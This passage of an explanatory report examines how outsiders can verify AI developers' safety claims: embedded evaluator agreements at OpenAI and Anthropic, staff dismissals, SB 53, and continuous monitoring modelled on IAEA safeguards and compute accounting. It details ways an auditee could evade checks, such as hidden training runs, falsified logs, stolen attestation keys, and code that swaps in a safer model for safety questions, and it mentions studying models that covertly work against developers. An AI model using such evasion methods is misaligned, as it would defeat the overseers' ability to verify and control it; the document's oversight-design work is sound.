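The release decision may show whether the omission was deliberate. The evaluator asks for the document that the approvers read, with its editing history. Tuesday's draft has a footnote explaining that 11 of the tests used the previous version of the model. The manager deleted the footnote on Wednesday, and the chief executive approved the release on Thursday. The deletion suggests deception, but the manager might have cut every footnote to fit a template, or considered the new version the same model with a small fix.

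The evaluator then interviews the engineer who ran the tests, the manager and one of the approvers, separately and if possible on the same day. Each has to say which tests were run on which version before learning what the logs show. If the engineer says she warned the manager that repeating the tests would take two weeks, and the manager says the question never came up, one of them is wrong, and their messages from that week may show which. If all three say everyone treated the two versions as one model, the cause is more likely a bad habit, and the evaluator should look for the same mistake in earlier releases.

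The evaluator should also run the other 11 tests on the released version. If it passes them all, the claim was false when the company made it, but the model may be as safe as people were told. If it fails two, the company released a model that its own policy should have stopped.

To defeat this check, the manager would have to alter the scheduler's records, the hashes and the editing history, and persuade the engineer to lie. In many companies different teams control those systems, so the manager would need accomplices, though one administrator with access to all of them could be enough. A cautious manager could also have avoided leaving evidence by asking in conversation, before anybody wrote the footnote, for it to be left out.

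### How METR checked four companies' claims

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, examined whether such agents could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

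Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. Charnock and colleagues add that METR had the companies answer a detailed questionnaire that METR designed.

METR could test a model's abilities itself, so it mainly had to trust that the company had supplied its most capable model. It had to rely more on the company's answers to learn how staff use AI. METR interviewed at least one Anthropic employee and could compare the answers with other sources, which should catch a careless reply, but a reply that several people had agreed on beforehand would be harder to catch.

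METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of an internal review of the report and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. A draft internal review is particularly useful because it may contain doubts that the final version omits.

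#### What the companies could keep out

For the four-company pilot, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, but could not veto the public report as a whole. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw without any public announcement until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR stands by its conclusions but says that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back. It sometimes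 left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

Companies' option to withdraw silently could matter more than the redactions. Suppose 100 assessments begin, 20 of them find a seriously embarrassing problem, and half of those 20 companies withdraw. The public then sees 90 reports, of which 10, or 11%, describe such a problem, while the true figure is 20%. METR's report names its four participants, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth company never joined or left when it saw what the assessment was likely to find.

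### The embedded-evaluator pledges

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Charnock and colleagues date the first assessment of this kind to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal systems. They count the six-day Hugging Face investigation as the second. Six days was short for the amount of material, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had only two days.

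In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman said on September 12 that his company would follow. He promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

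The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, described what such access should include. Evaluators should see the same systems, data and tools as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. They should control what their reports say and be able to reach the company's board directly. The company could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, and would have to do so within a time limit.

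#### OpenAI's agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16), OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's description of each organisation's work with the organisation's own.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
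| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) so far; a separate test of monitoring is planned | Samples of intermediate versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; a few models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
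| Goodfire, which analyses models' internal computations | Problems that arise during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work, which would make it useful to OpenAI but less useful to anyone who wants an independent check on the company.

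#### Apollo's terms

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

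Apollo will publish two reports. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, even if that information is evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can publish information from these discussions only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. An attestation is a form of written representation, but here the company, by signing or declining, also decides whether the public hears what its employees said.

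The rule is meant to prevent evaluators from unfairly publishing rumours as findings, since an engineer may repeat one about a project she never worked on. But suppose the AI company in the release-test example had the same terms, and the engineer told an evaluator about the deleted footnote. If she was not on the approved list, the evaluator would have to tell the company before discussing it further, and the manager might find out. If she was on the list, the evaluator could publish the story only with the company's attestation or independent evidence, such as the document's editing history. If the company withheld that history and refused to attest, the public would learn that a question remained open, but probably not what the engineer had said.

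Even so, her tip would be valuable, because the evaluator would know which document to ask for.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement. This is an improvement on the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required OpenAI's written approval before an assessor published anything. One excerpt also classed the contract's terms as confidential, so an assessor might not have been free to say how much OpenAI had restricted the work.

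#### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions.

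Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This leaves a large gap in the public findings, because a developer's most capable model is often one it has not released. However, an unredacted version of the findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can approach directly if it cannot resolve a dispute with the company. A deceptive manager would therefore have to worry about the committee seeing evidence that the public never sees, unless the committee was helping to deceive the public.

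#### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce's announcement says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI acknowledges, in a footnote that Mother Jones quotes, that METR had proposed a broader assessment than the one OpenAI agreed to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

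Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A new employee with the same restrictions would find it hard to do the job.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that assessors have a process for getting statements from the company about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

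The reply is a fair defence of the pilot, since several outside teams will see things that no outsider saw a year earlier, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz points out that the company did not mention Altman's stronger September pledge, and he worries that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge. He also welcomes the pilot and hopes it will lead to more.

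#### Anthropic since September

Amodei committed to a continuing arrangement, which goes further than a pilot of a few weeks or months. By early November, METR's list of its work included a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but no embedded assessment at Anthropic after the one in March. A review of a risk report can be demanding, as METR's earlier one was, but it starts from a document the company wrote.

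Access also remains voluntary. Shortly before Amodei's pledge, Anthropic reportedly declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the report to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The institute had worked with Anthropic before, so evaluators who get access to one model cannot assume they will get access to the next.

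### Why contact with staff matters

Employees know things that nobody has written down, such as which test everyone distrusts or which approval is a formality. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may also tell an evaluator about concerns they have not raised with management. An evaluator working on site gives them someone to report these concerns to. In other industries, employees' tips expose far more fraud than outside auditors do.

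It matters a great deal who chooses the interviewees. Suppose 20 employees know that a manager altered a log, and each would tell an evaluator in private with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n interviewees speaks up is:

1 − 0.9^n

The chance is 41% if the evaluator interviews five of the 20, and 88% if the evaluator interviews all of them. If the manager chooses five people who know nothing about the log, the chance is zero, however skilled the interviewer. If employees become frightened and the probability per person falls to 2%, interviewing all 20 gives only a 33% chance. These numbers are invented, and in reality employees' willingness to talk is unlikely to be independent, because they may be encouraged when a colleague speaks up or silenced when one loses their job.

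#### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 8, 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, made their objections public. Two of them said their dismissals were linked to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual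 property, which he denied.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company has not publicly said what the researchers did.

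The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important. To judge, an outsider would need to see the policy, the investigation's findings, and how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rule. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. The November agreement suggests that it has not, though the agreed work is narrower than METR proposed.

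Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may affect what other employees tell evaluators. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become more afraid to speak openly. They had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because an employee who reads both accounts still doesn't know which conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with each evaluator and by promising not to punish them for answering truthfully.

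#### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

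SB 53's protection applies to reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators, so an engineer who told METR about an altered log might have no protection under SB 53 for that conversation, though she could have it if she also told the attorney general. Other employment laws might help her. Contracts for embedded evaluators could close this gap by protecting reports to evaluators in the same way. No public information shows whether SB 53 applies to the three dismissals at OpenAI.

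### What could these terms reveal?

The OpenAI pilots should be good at finding errors. If a monitoring tool has stopped recording some transcripts, an expert who works with the records for weeks may well notice. The staff who made the mistake will usually want to help, so it matters less that OpenAI chose them.

Selective disclosure is harder to find, and whether an assessor can detect it depends on where the selection took place. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, so if OpenAI's staff had reported only the reassuring transcripts from that run, METR's samples could expose the omission. But if the worst behaviour occurred in a different run, METR's samples would not include it. Transluce will review selected tests and can report refusals only for material it thought to request. A complete list of the company's models, training runs and tests would help more than extra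 time, because each assessor could then say what share of them it had seen.

The terms are much weaker against organised deception. A group of managers would know the assessors' subjects and working dates in advance. They could keep some employees off the approved list and withhold a damaging record by citing security or intellectual property. They would still risk exposure, because six people who spend four months among the staff may notice a contradiction, and too many refusals would look suspicious in a published report. This access looks closest to AAL-2 of the AI Assurance Levels, at which auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

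None of this is evidence that OpenAI is deceiving anyone. An honest company might ask for the same terms because it worries about leaks.

### Security, trade secrets and privacy

The risk of leaks and theft gives developers good reason to restrict access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

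But that risk is partly a reason to let evaluators work on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who uses a company computer on the company's premises doesn't need access to the model over the internet. They list safeguards from other fields. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer, may not take copies away, and have each inspection logged. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to a bank's systems. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. Under a similar rule, an embedded evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

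Sampling also helps. A developer may not want to share its entire collection of training tasks in case someone copies it, but a few tasks picked at random reveal much less about its methods. The evaluator should draw the sample, because the developer could leave out the tasks that taught the model to cheat.

Internal messages are the hardest case because they contain medical news, complaints about colleagues and customers' data, and nobody should hand all the messages to an outsider. An independent lawyer could search them for agreed names, dates and subjects, remove private material, and pass on the rest. The lawyer should report how many messages each search found and how many the evaluator received. If 400 messages mention a failed test and the evaluator gets 12, somebody should have to explain why the other 388 were withheld.

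Developers may also fear embarrassment or lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting them check a report for accuracy and publish a response, which seems reasonable. They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause would protect a company with something to hide at least as well as one with nothing to hide. If a developer insists on it, the evaluator should at least be free to announce that the work began and that the developer ended it.

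Some safeguards against leaks can help a deceiver. An escort sees whom the evaluator meets, and a log of the evaluator's searches shows what the evaluator suspects. If a manager learns on Monday that the evaluator has searched for the refusal test, the manager can prepare an explanation before Tuesday's interview. The company's security staff may need these logs, but the managers under review do not, so the contract can bar those managers from seeing them until the evaluator has finished.

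## Can continuous monitoring show that nothing is being hidden?

An evaluator who spends four months inside an AI company learns little about what the company did before or will do after. Continuous monitoring narrows this gap with sensors, automatic logs and repeated checks that keep running when no auditor is on site. It can make hiding something in a monitored system very hard, but it reveals nothing about a system the auditor doesn't know exists.

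### What continuity adds

Suppose an AI company switches off a safety filter on one day in ten, to please customers who find it annoying. An auditor who comes once a year on an agreed date will find the filter on. If the auditor instead tests the public product on 12 random days without notice, the chance of finding the filter off at least once is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. An automatic test every hour would catch it on the first day the filter was off, as long as the company couldn't tell the test from ordinary use.

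Continuous monitoring also produces records before anyone knows which of them the auditor will examine. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators report their activity almost as it happens, in what inspectors call mailbox declarations. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on a random date and compare the declarations with what is in the building, so operators have to commit to figures without knowing whether anyone will check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, calls this a short notice random inspection in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

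The manager who altered the safety test's log had a week between seeing the true score and the auditor's visit. If the testing software had sent every score to the auditor within a minute, he would have had to tamper with the software before he knew the result.

Monitoring can also warn the auditor that an earlier finding no longer holds. In the release-test example, the company trained its model further after 11 of the 12 tests, and nobody repeated them. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each finding lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings. If a condition changes, the certification is flagged or downgraded until somebody reviews the change. They suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, looking at training runs and releases as they happen, and leaving the product's day-to-day behaviour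 to automatic checks.

It is harder to decide which changes should trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies may update their systems far more often than firms in other regulated industries do, and that nobody has agreed how large a change should be to trigger one. A certificate would be void most of the time if every edit to a product's standing instructions voided it.

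How often to check also depends on how quickly someone could do harm. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if it started from spent reactor fuel. It uses such estimates to decide how quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion. Retraining a model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests may take less than a day, so someone could do it and undo it between monthly checks.

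### What inspectors missed in Iraq

In the 1980s Iraq's agreement with the IAEA covered all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but inspectors concentrated on the material Iraq had declared, such as the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency discovered that Iraq had an advanced weapons programme, even though it had been "outwardly in full compliance" with its obligations, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (2002).

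Inspectors had very little information at first. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the press had speculated about secret activities for years, but nobody had hard information. National governments held what additional information existed, and they now passed on edited versions. Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until October 1991, when it admitted during the seventh inspection that it had studied weapon design at Al Tuwaitha, the same complex that housed its safeguarded reactors. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraqi authorities later confirmed that they had gone to great lengths to conceal or destroy evidence. They released considerably more information only after August 1995, when Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons programmes, left the country.

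Iraq had also planned a crash programme to extract weapons material from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but war damage to its installations prevented this, and no safeguarded fuel was missing. The IAEA concluded that the extraction would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation". The inspections would therefore probably have detected the removal of declared fuel, though perhaps only after Iraq had used it, but they failed to detect the programme that Iraq had not declared.

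The IAEA's governing board concluded that existing agreements already gave the agency the right and the duty to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a set of proposals for doing this. It could adopt some under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority from each state, and these led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol must declare more, including their uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places.

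*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), traces the protocol to events in South Africa and North Korea as well as Iraq. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. It had secretly dismantled its seven devices by 1991, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). Inspectors there could start from a history the state had volunteered, which must have been easier than uncovering one it denied.

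Since 1999 the IAEA has concluded for some states that all their nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". To reach it, the agency must find no indication that anyone has diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The IAEA doesn't claim absolute assurance, but it looks beyond the declared sites. An AI auditor who watched every declared data centre but looked nowhere else would be in much the same position as the inspectors in Iraq before 1991.

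### Accounting for plutonium

Inspectors also check whether the declared material adds up. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between the amount that the books show and the amount that is physically there:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If it measures only 102 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

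For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero. A plant that handles powders or liquids will rarely get exactly zero because its measurements are imprecise, so inspectors have to decide how large a MUF should raise an alarm.

Suppose the measurement error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. They should then raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 × 2, or about 3.3 kg. If somebody has taken 8 kg, the MUF will exceed this threshold about 99% of the time. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can't exclude the possibility of a nuclear explosive device. If somebody has taken only 3 kg, the chance of an alarm is about 44%. A lower false-alarm rate means missing more thefts:

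| Plutonium taken | Chance of an alarm, 5% false alarms | Chance of an alarm, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg | 44% | 20% |
| 8 kg | 99% | 95% |

A patient thief could take 3 kg a year for three years. Inspectors can add up the yearly balances. If the errors are independent, the three-year total has a standard deviation of about 3.5 kg, and the missing 9 kg would raise an alarm about 83% of the time. Testing each year separately would catch the thief about as often, but it would raise at least one false alarm at 14% of honest plants instead of 5%.

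The method gets weaker as the plant gets bigger. The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If such a plant handled 8,000 kg a year, the standard deviation of the error would be 80 kg. Taking 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than taking nothing. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals and cameras, which can show that somebody opened a container even when the amount missing is too small to measure.

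### Accounting for computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so an auditor can look for undeclared training runs in a similar way, by comparing a company's computing capacity with the uses it declares. This is called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the data centre's operator has to show that too few unexplained chip operations remain for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for their work. A developer could use these receipts to show that no job belonged to a forbidden training run and that the jobs add up to the data centres' full capacity, while keeping the models and data secret.

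Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and the auditor examines a period of 90 days. The capacity is:

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours

The company documents 97% of it. The unexplained 3% comes to about 6.5 million chip-hours, as much as 3,000 chips would supply if they ran the whole time. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that is enough for:

6.48 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations

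Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The unexplained 3% could supply almost half of that in 90 days and all of it in 270. A model trained with that much computing power would not rival today's best, but retraining an existing model to remove its safeguards takes only a tiny fraction as much. Explaining 97% of capacity therefore rules out only large hidden runs. Brundage and colleagues allow for this in their sample conclusion for AAL-3, where they claim only that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold.

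#### How much work should the chips have done?

The 3% figure also depends on the auditor knowing how many hours the declared work took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of a chip's capacity that goes to useful work ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming.

Suppose each chip could in theory perform 10^15 operations a second, so that 4 × 10^14 is 40% of its capacity. The company declares work that would fill all 90 days at 40%, but its engineers have secretly found a way to reach 50%. They finish the declared work in 80% of the time, which leaves about 43 million chip-hours, enough for about 8 × 10^25 operations, or nearly four times the estimate for GPT-4. An auditor who assumes 40% would find no hours missing. If the auditor assumes 50% to be safe, an honest company that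 manages only 40% will be unable to explain a fifth of its hours.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor estimate the best efficiency a company could achieve in practice, and help honest companies reach it. The auditor could also meter the chips' electricity use to calculate how much work they did. But a chip's energy use also depends on the task and on the chip's temperature and wear, and when Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Finally, the auditor could check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared job. A secret efficiency gain might produce an unfamiliar pattern, though a company might learn to imitate the expected one.

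The auditor can avoid the problem for some chips. Thousands of chips constantly exchange data in a large training run, so a group with only slow connections to the rest can't take part, however efficiently it works. Training also tends to keep many chips steadily busy and to produce characteristic traffic between them, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Observing a single chip reveals much less, because training and ordinary use consist of the same basic arithmetic.

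#### Old tricks in a new setting

Several of the concealment methods that the IAEA lists have close parallels in computing. Some of the examples on the right come from Baker and colleagues:

| Method | In a nuclear plant | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the measurement error | Take less plutonium than the balance can detect | Keep a hidden run within the unexplained hours |
| Exaggerate what the declared work used up | Overstate the plutonium that went into waste | Declare calculations that the chips never performed |
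| Substitute something cheaper | Replace a fuel assembly with a dummy | Declare answers from a large model but produce them with a small one |
| Count the same thing twice | Borrow plutonium from another plant during an inspection | Declare one job as two |

The IAEA may counter borrowing by inspecting two plants at the same time. An AI auditor could likewise compare same-day records from all of a company's data centres and look for duplicate jobs.

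#### Where the analogy fails

Somebody may find stolen plutonium years after the theft, but an auditor who misses an unexplained chip-hour has only records to go on afterwards. A training run leaves behind a model, which is a file that anyone with access can copy quickly. It doesn't leave physical traces like the microscopic particles that nuclear inspectors collect with a cotton cloth to learn what people handled in a room.

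The amount that matters is also less stable for computation than for plutonium. The IAEA can keep using 8 kg as its threshold for plutonium, but as training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of a given ability, so a limit agreed today could be too generous in two years.

Even so, computing power is easier to account for than the other inputs to a model. Baker and colleagues compare it with data, algorithms, skilled staff, electricity and water. A dataset or an algorithm can be stored on a pocket-sized drive, but AI chips have a large physical footprint and a fairly narrow use, so an auditor can count them without examining everything else the company does.

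### Making the records harder to fake

Compute accounting depends on the company's records of what its chips did. A manager who can rewrite those records can make the accounts balance whatever the chips were doing. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such records harder to fake.

#### Tamper-evident logs

In a tamper-evident log, the software calculates a hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it has to send the latest hash to the auditor at regular intervals. After that, it can't change earlier entries without causing a mismatch with the hash the auditor already has.

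This proves that nobody has changed an entry since the auditor received the hash. It would have exposed the manager who altered the log in the week before the audit. But the auditor still has to assume that the software recorded everything and that the entries were true when it wrote them. If a manager had rigged the grading program to count partial answers as refusals, the log would have been false and its hashes would still have matched.

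The cryptography is well established and cheap. Storing the underlying data is also cheap, since Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping users' prompts for later checks would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing them. Covering every system in a large company without gaps would be much harder, and Brundage and colleagues reserve logging on that scale for AAL-4.

#### Hardware attestation

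Attestation, in computing, is a cryptographic report from a chip about what the chip is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, and it can do the same for a model. It then signs the result with its key, and the auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's help. An auditor could use this to confirm that a public service is running the same model that passed the safety tests, without seeing the model.

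The report proves that that hash was signed with a genuine key. To conclude that the chip ran that model, the auditor must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. The auditor also has to know what the software does, since software written to deceive also has a valid hash. And the report covers one chip, so it can't show that the company has no others.

Some of this technology is already in use, because customers want to protect their data from the companies that own the servers. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested it for AI evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The tests used the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips, which let each side keep its information from the other. As of January 2026, such tests had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

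The keys can also be stolen. In October 2025, university researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines using equipment that cost less than $1,000, connected between a server's processor and its memory. With such keys, an attacker could pretend to be running AI work in Nvidia's protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an outside hacker rarely has but an AI company that runs its own data centre always has. Attestation is therefore currently weakest against the AI company itself, the party an auditor worries about most.

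#### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to show that a model came from the data and code the developer declared. During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model. The auditor picks pairs of consecutive versions at random, repeats the training between them on a trusted computer, and checks that the result matches the later version.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the records of 50 are false. If the auditor repeats 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one of the 50 is about 95%. Repeating 60 segments takes 6% of the original computing power. For a run of GPT-4's estimated size, that would be about 850,000 chip-hours, or $1.7 million at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues use for an H100 chip.

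Random checks are much worse at catching a developer who has joined the records of two different runs, because only the segment at the join is false. An auditor who repeats 60 of the 1,000 segments would find it 6% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as checking for sudden jumps in the model's weights.

The code might also be deceptive. A program might appear to train the model while copying in weights calculated earlier and hidden in the data, or it might substitute a safer model whenever a question is about safety. Defences include making the developer use random starting weights and a random order of training data, and testing whether each version of the model has memorised the data it was just trained on. Baker and colleagues report that researchers have tried such defences only in limited experiments,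 and that someone may invent a new attack.

Developers can't fix the order of the data in advance when the model generates data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily on this kind of training. Even honest runs can be hard to repeat exactly, because many chips round their calculations slightly differently each time.

Baker and colleagues expected in July 2025 that a determined state could probably get round such technical checks until they had improved substantially. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with existing technology. Small demonstrations have shown that parts of the system work, but not that the whole system would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner wanted to defeat it.

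### How could a company get round the monitoring?

The auditee owns the building where the sensors are installed. It could power some chips through a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, and the electricity meter would work correctly but miss the power those chips use. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting the site for both, and checking the meter's readings against the heat that the cooling system removes.

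The IAEA has faced this problem for decades. Its electronic seals monitor a loop of cable around a container and log every opening. If a seal is broken, inspectors measure the material again to check for theft, since somebody may have broken the seal by accident. Where remeasuring would be difficult, the IAEA normally uses two surveillance measures at once. The AAL-4 proposals for AI include taking apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and paying experts to attack the monitoring system before a dishonest auditee does.

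A company could also rent chips outside the monitored data centres. At $2 an hour, the 6.5 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost about $13 million. A leading AI company could easily afford that but would find it hard to hide from its accountants. An auditor can look for the payments and ask the big cloud providers what the company has rented, as one would ask a bank about an account. These checks work less well if a friendly firm rents the chips on the company's behalf.

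Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem. Satellite images may help find them, and intelligence agencies may hear of them, but a private auditor can't order intelligence work or a search. Employees are a more realistic source of information. A large AI project involves hundreds of people, and a secret data centre also needs builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. Brundage and colleagues propose rewarding people who report undeclared computing.

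Staff may fear that managers will find out who talked. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company regularly send all the relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, for visits of equal length. A manager could then see that an engineer had been there, but not whether she had reported anything. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small, loyal group might still keep a secret.

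### False alarms, secrecy and expense

Continuous monitoring gives the auditor many more chances to be wrong. If the auditor tests 20 data centres every month with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will get about 12 false alarms a year even if everyone is honest. After a few years, the staff may stop taking alarms seriously, and a company could encourage that by triggering a few harmless ones. Lowering the rate to 1% leaves two or three a year, but also makes small violations easier to miss.

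The auditor's first response to an alarm should take little effort, such as repeating one job, reading a second sensor or asking for the missing record. These checks should resolve most false alarms.

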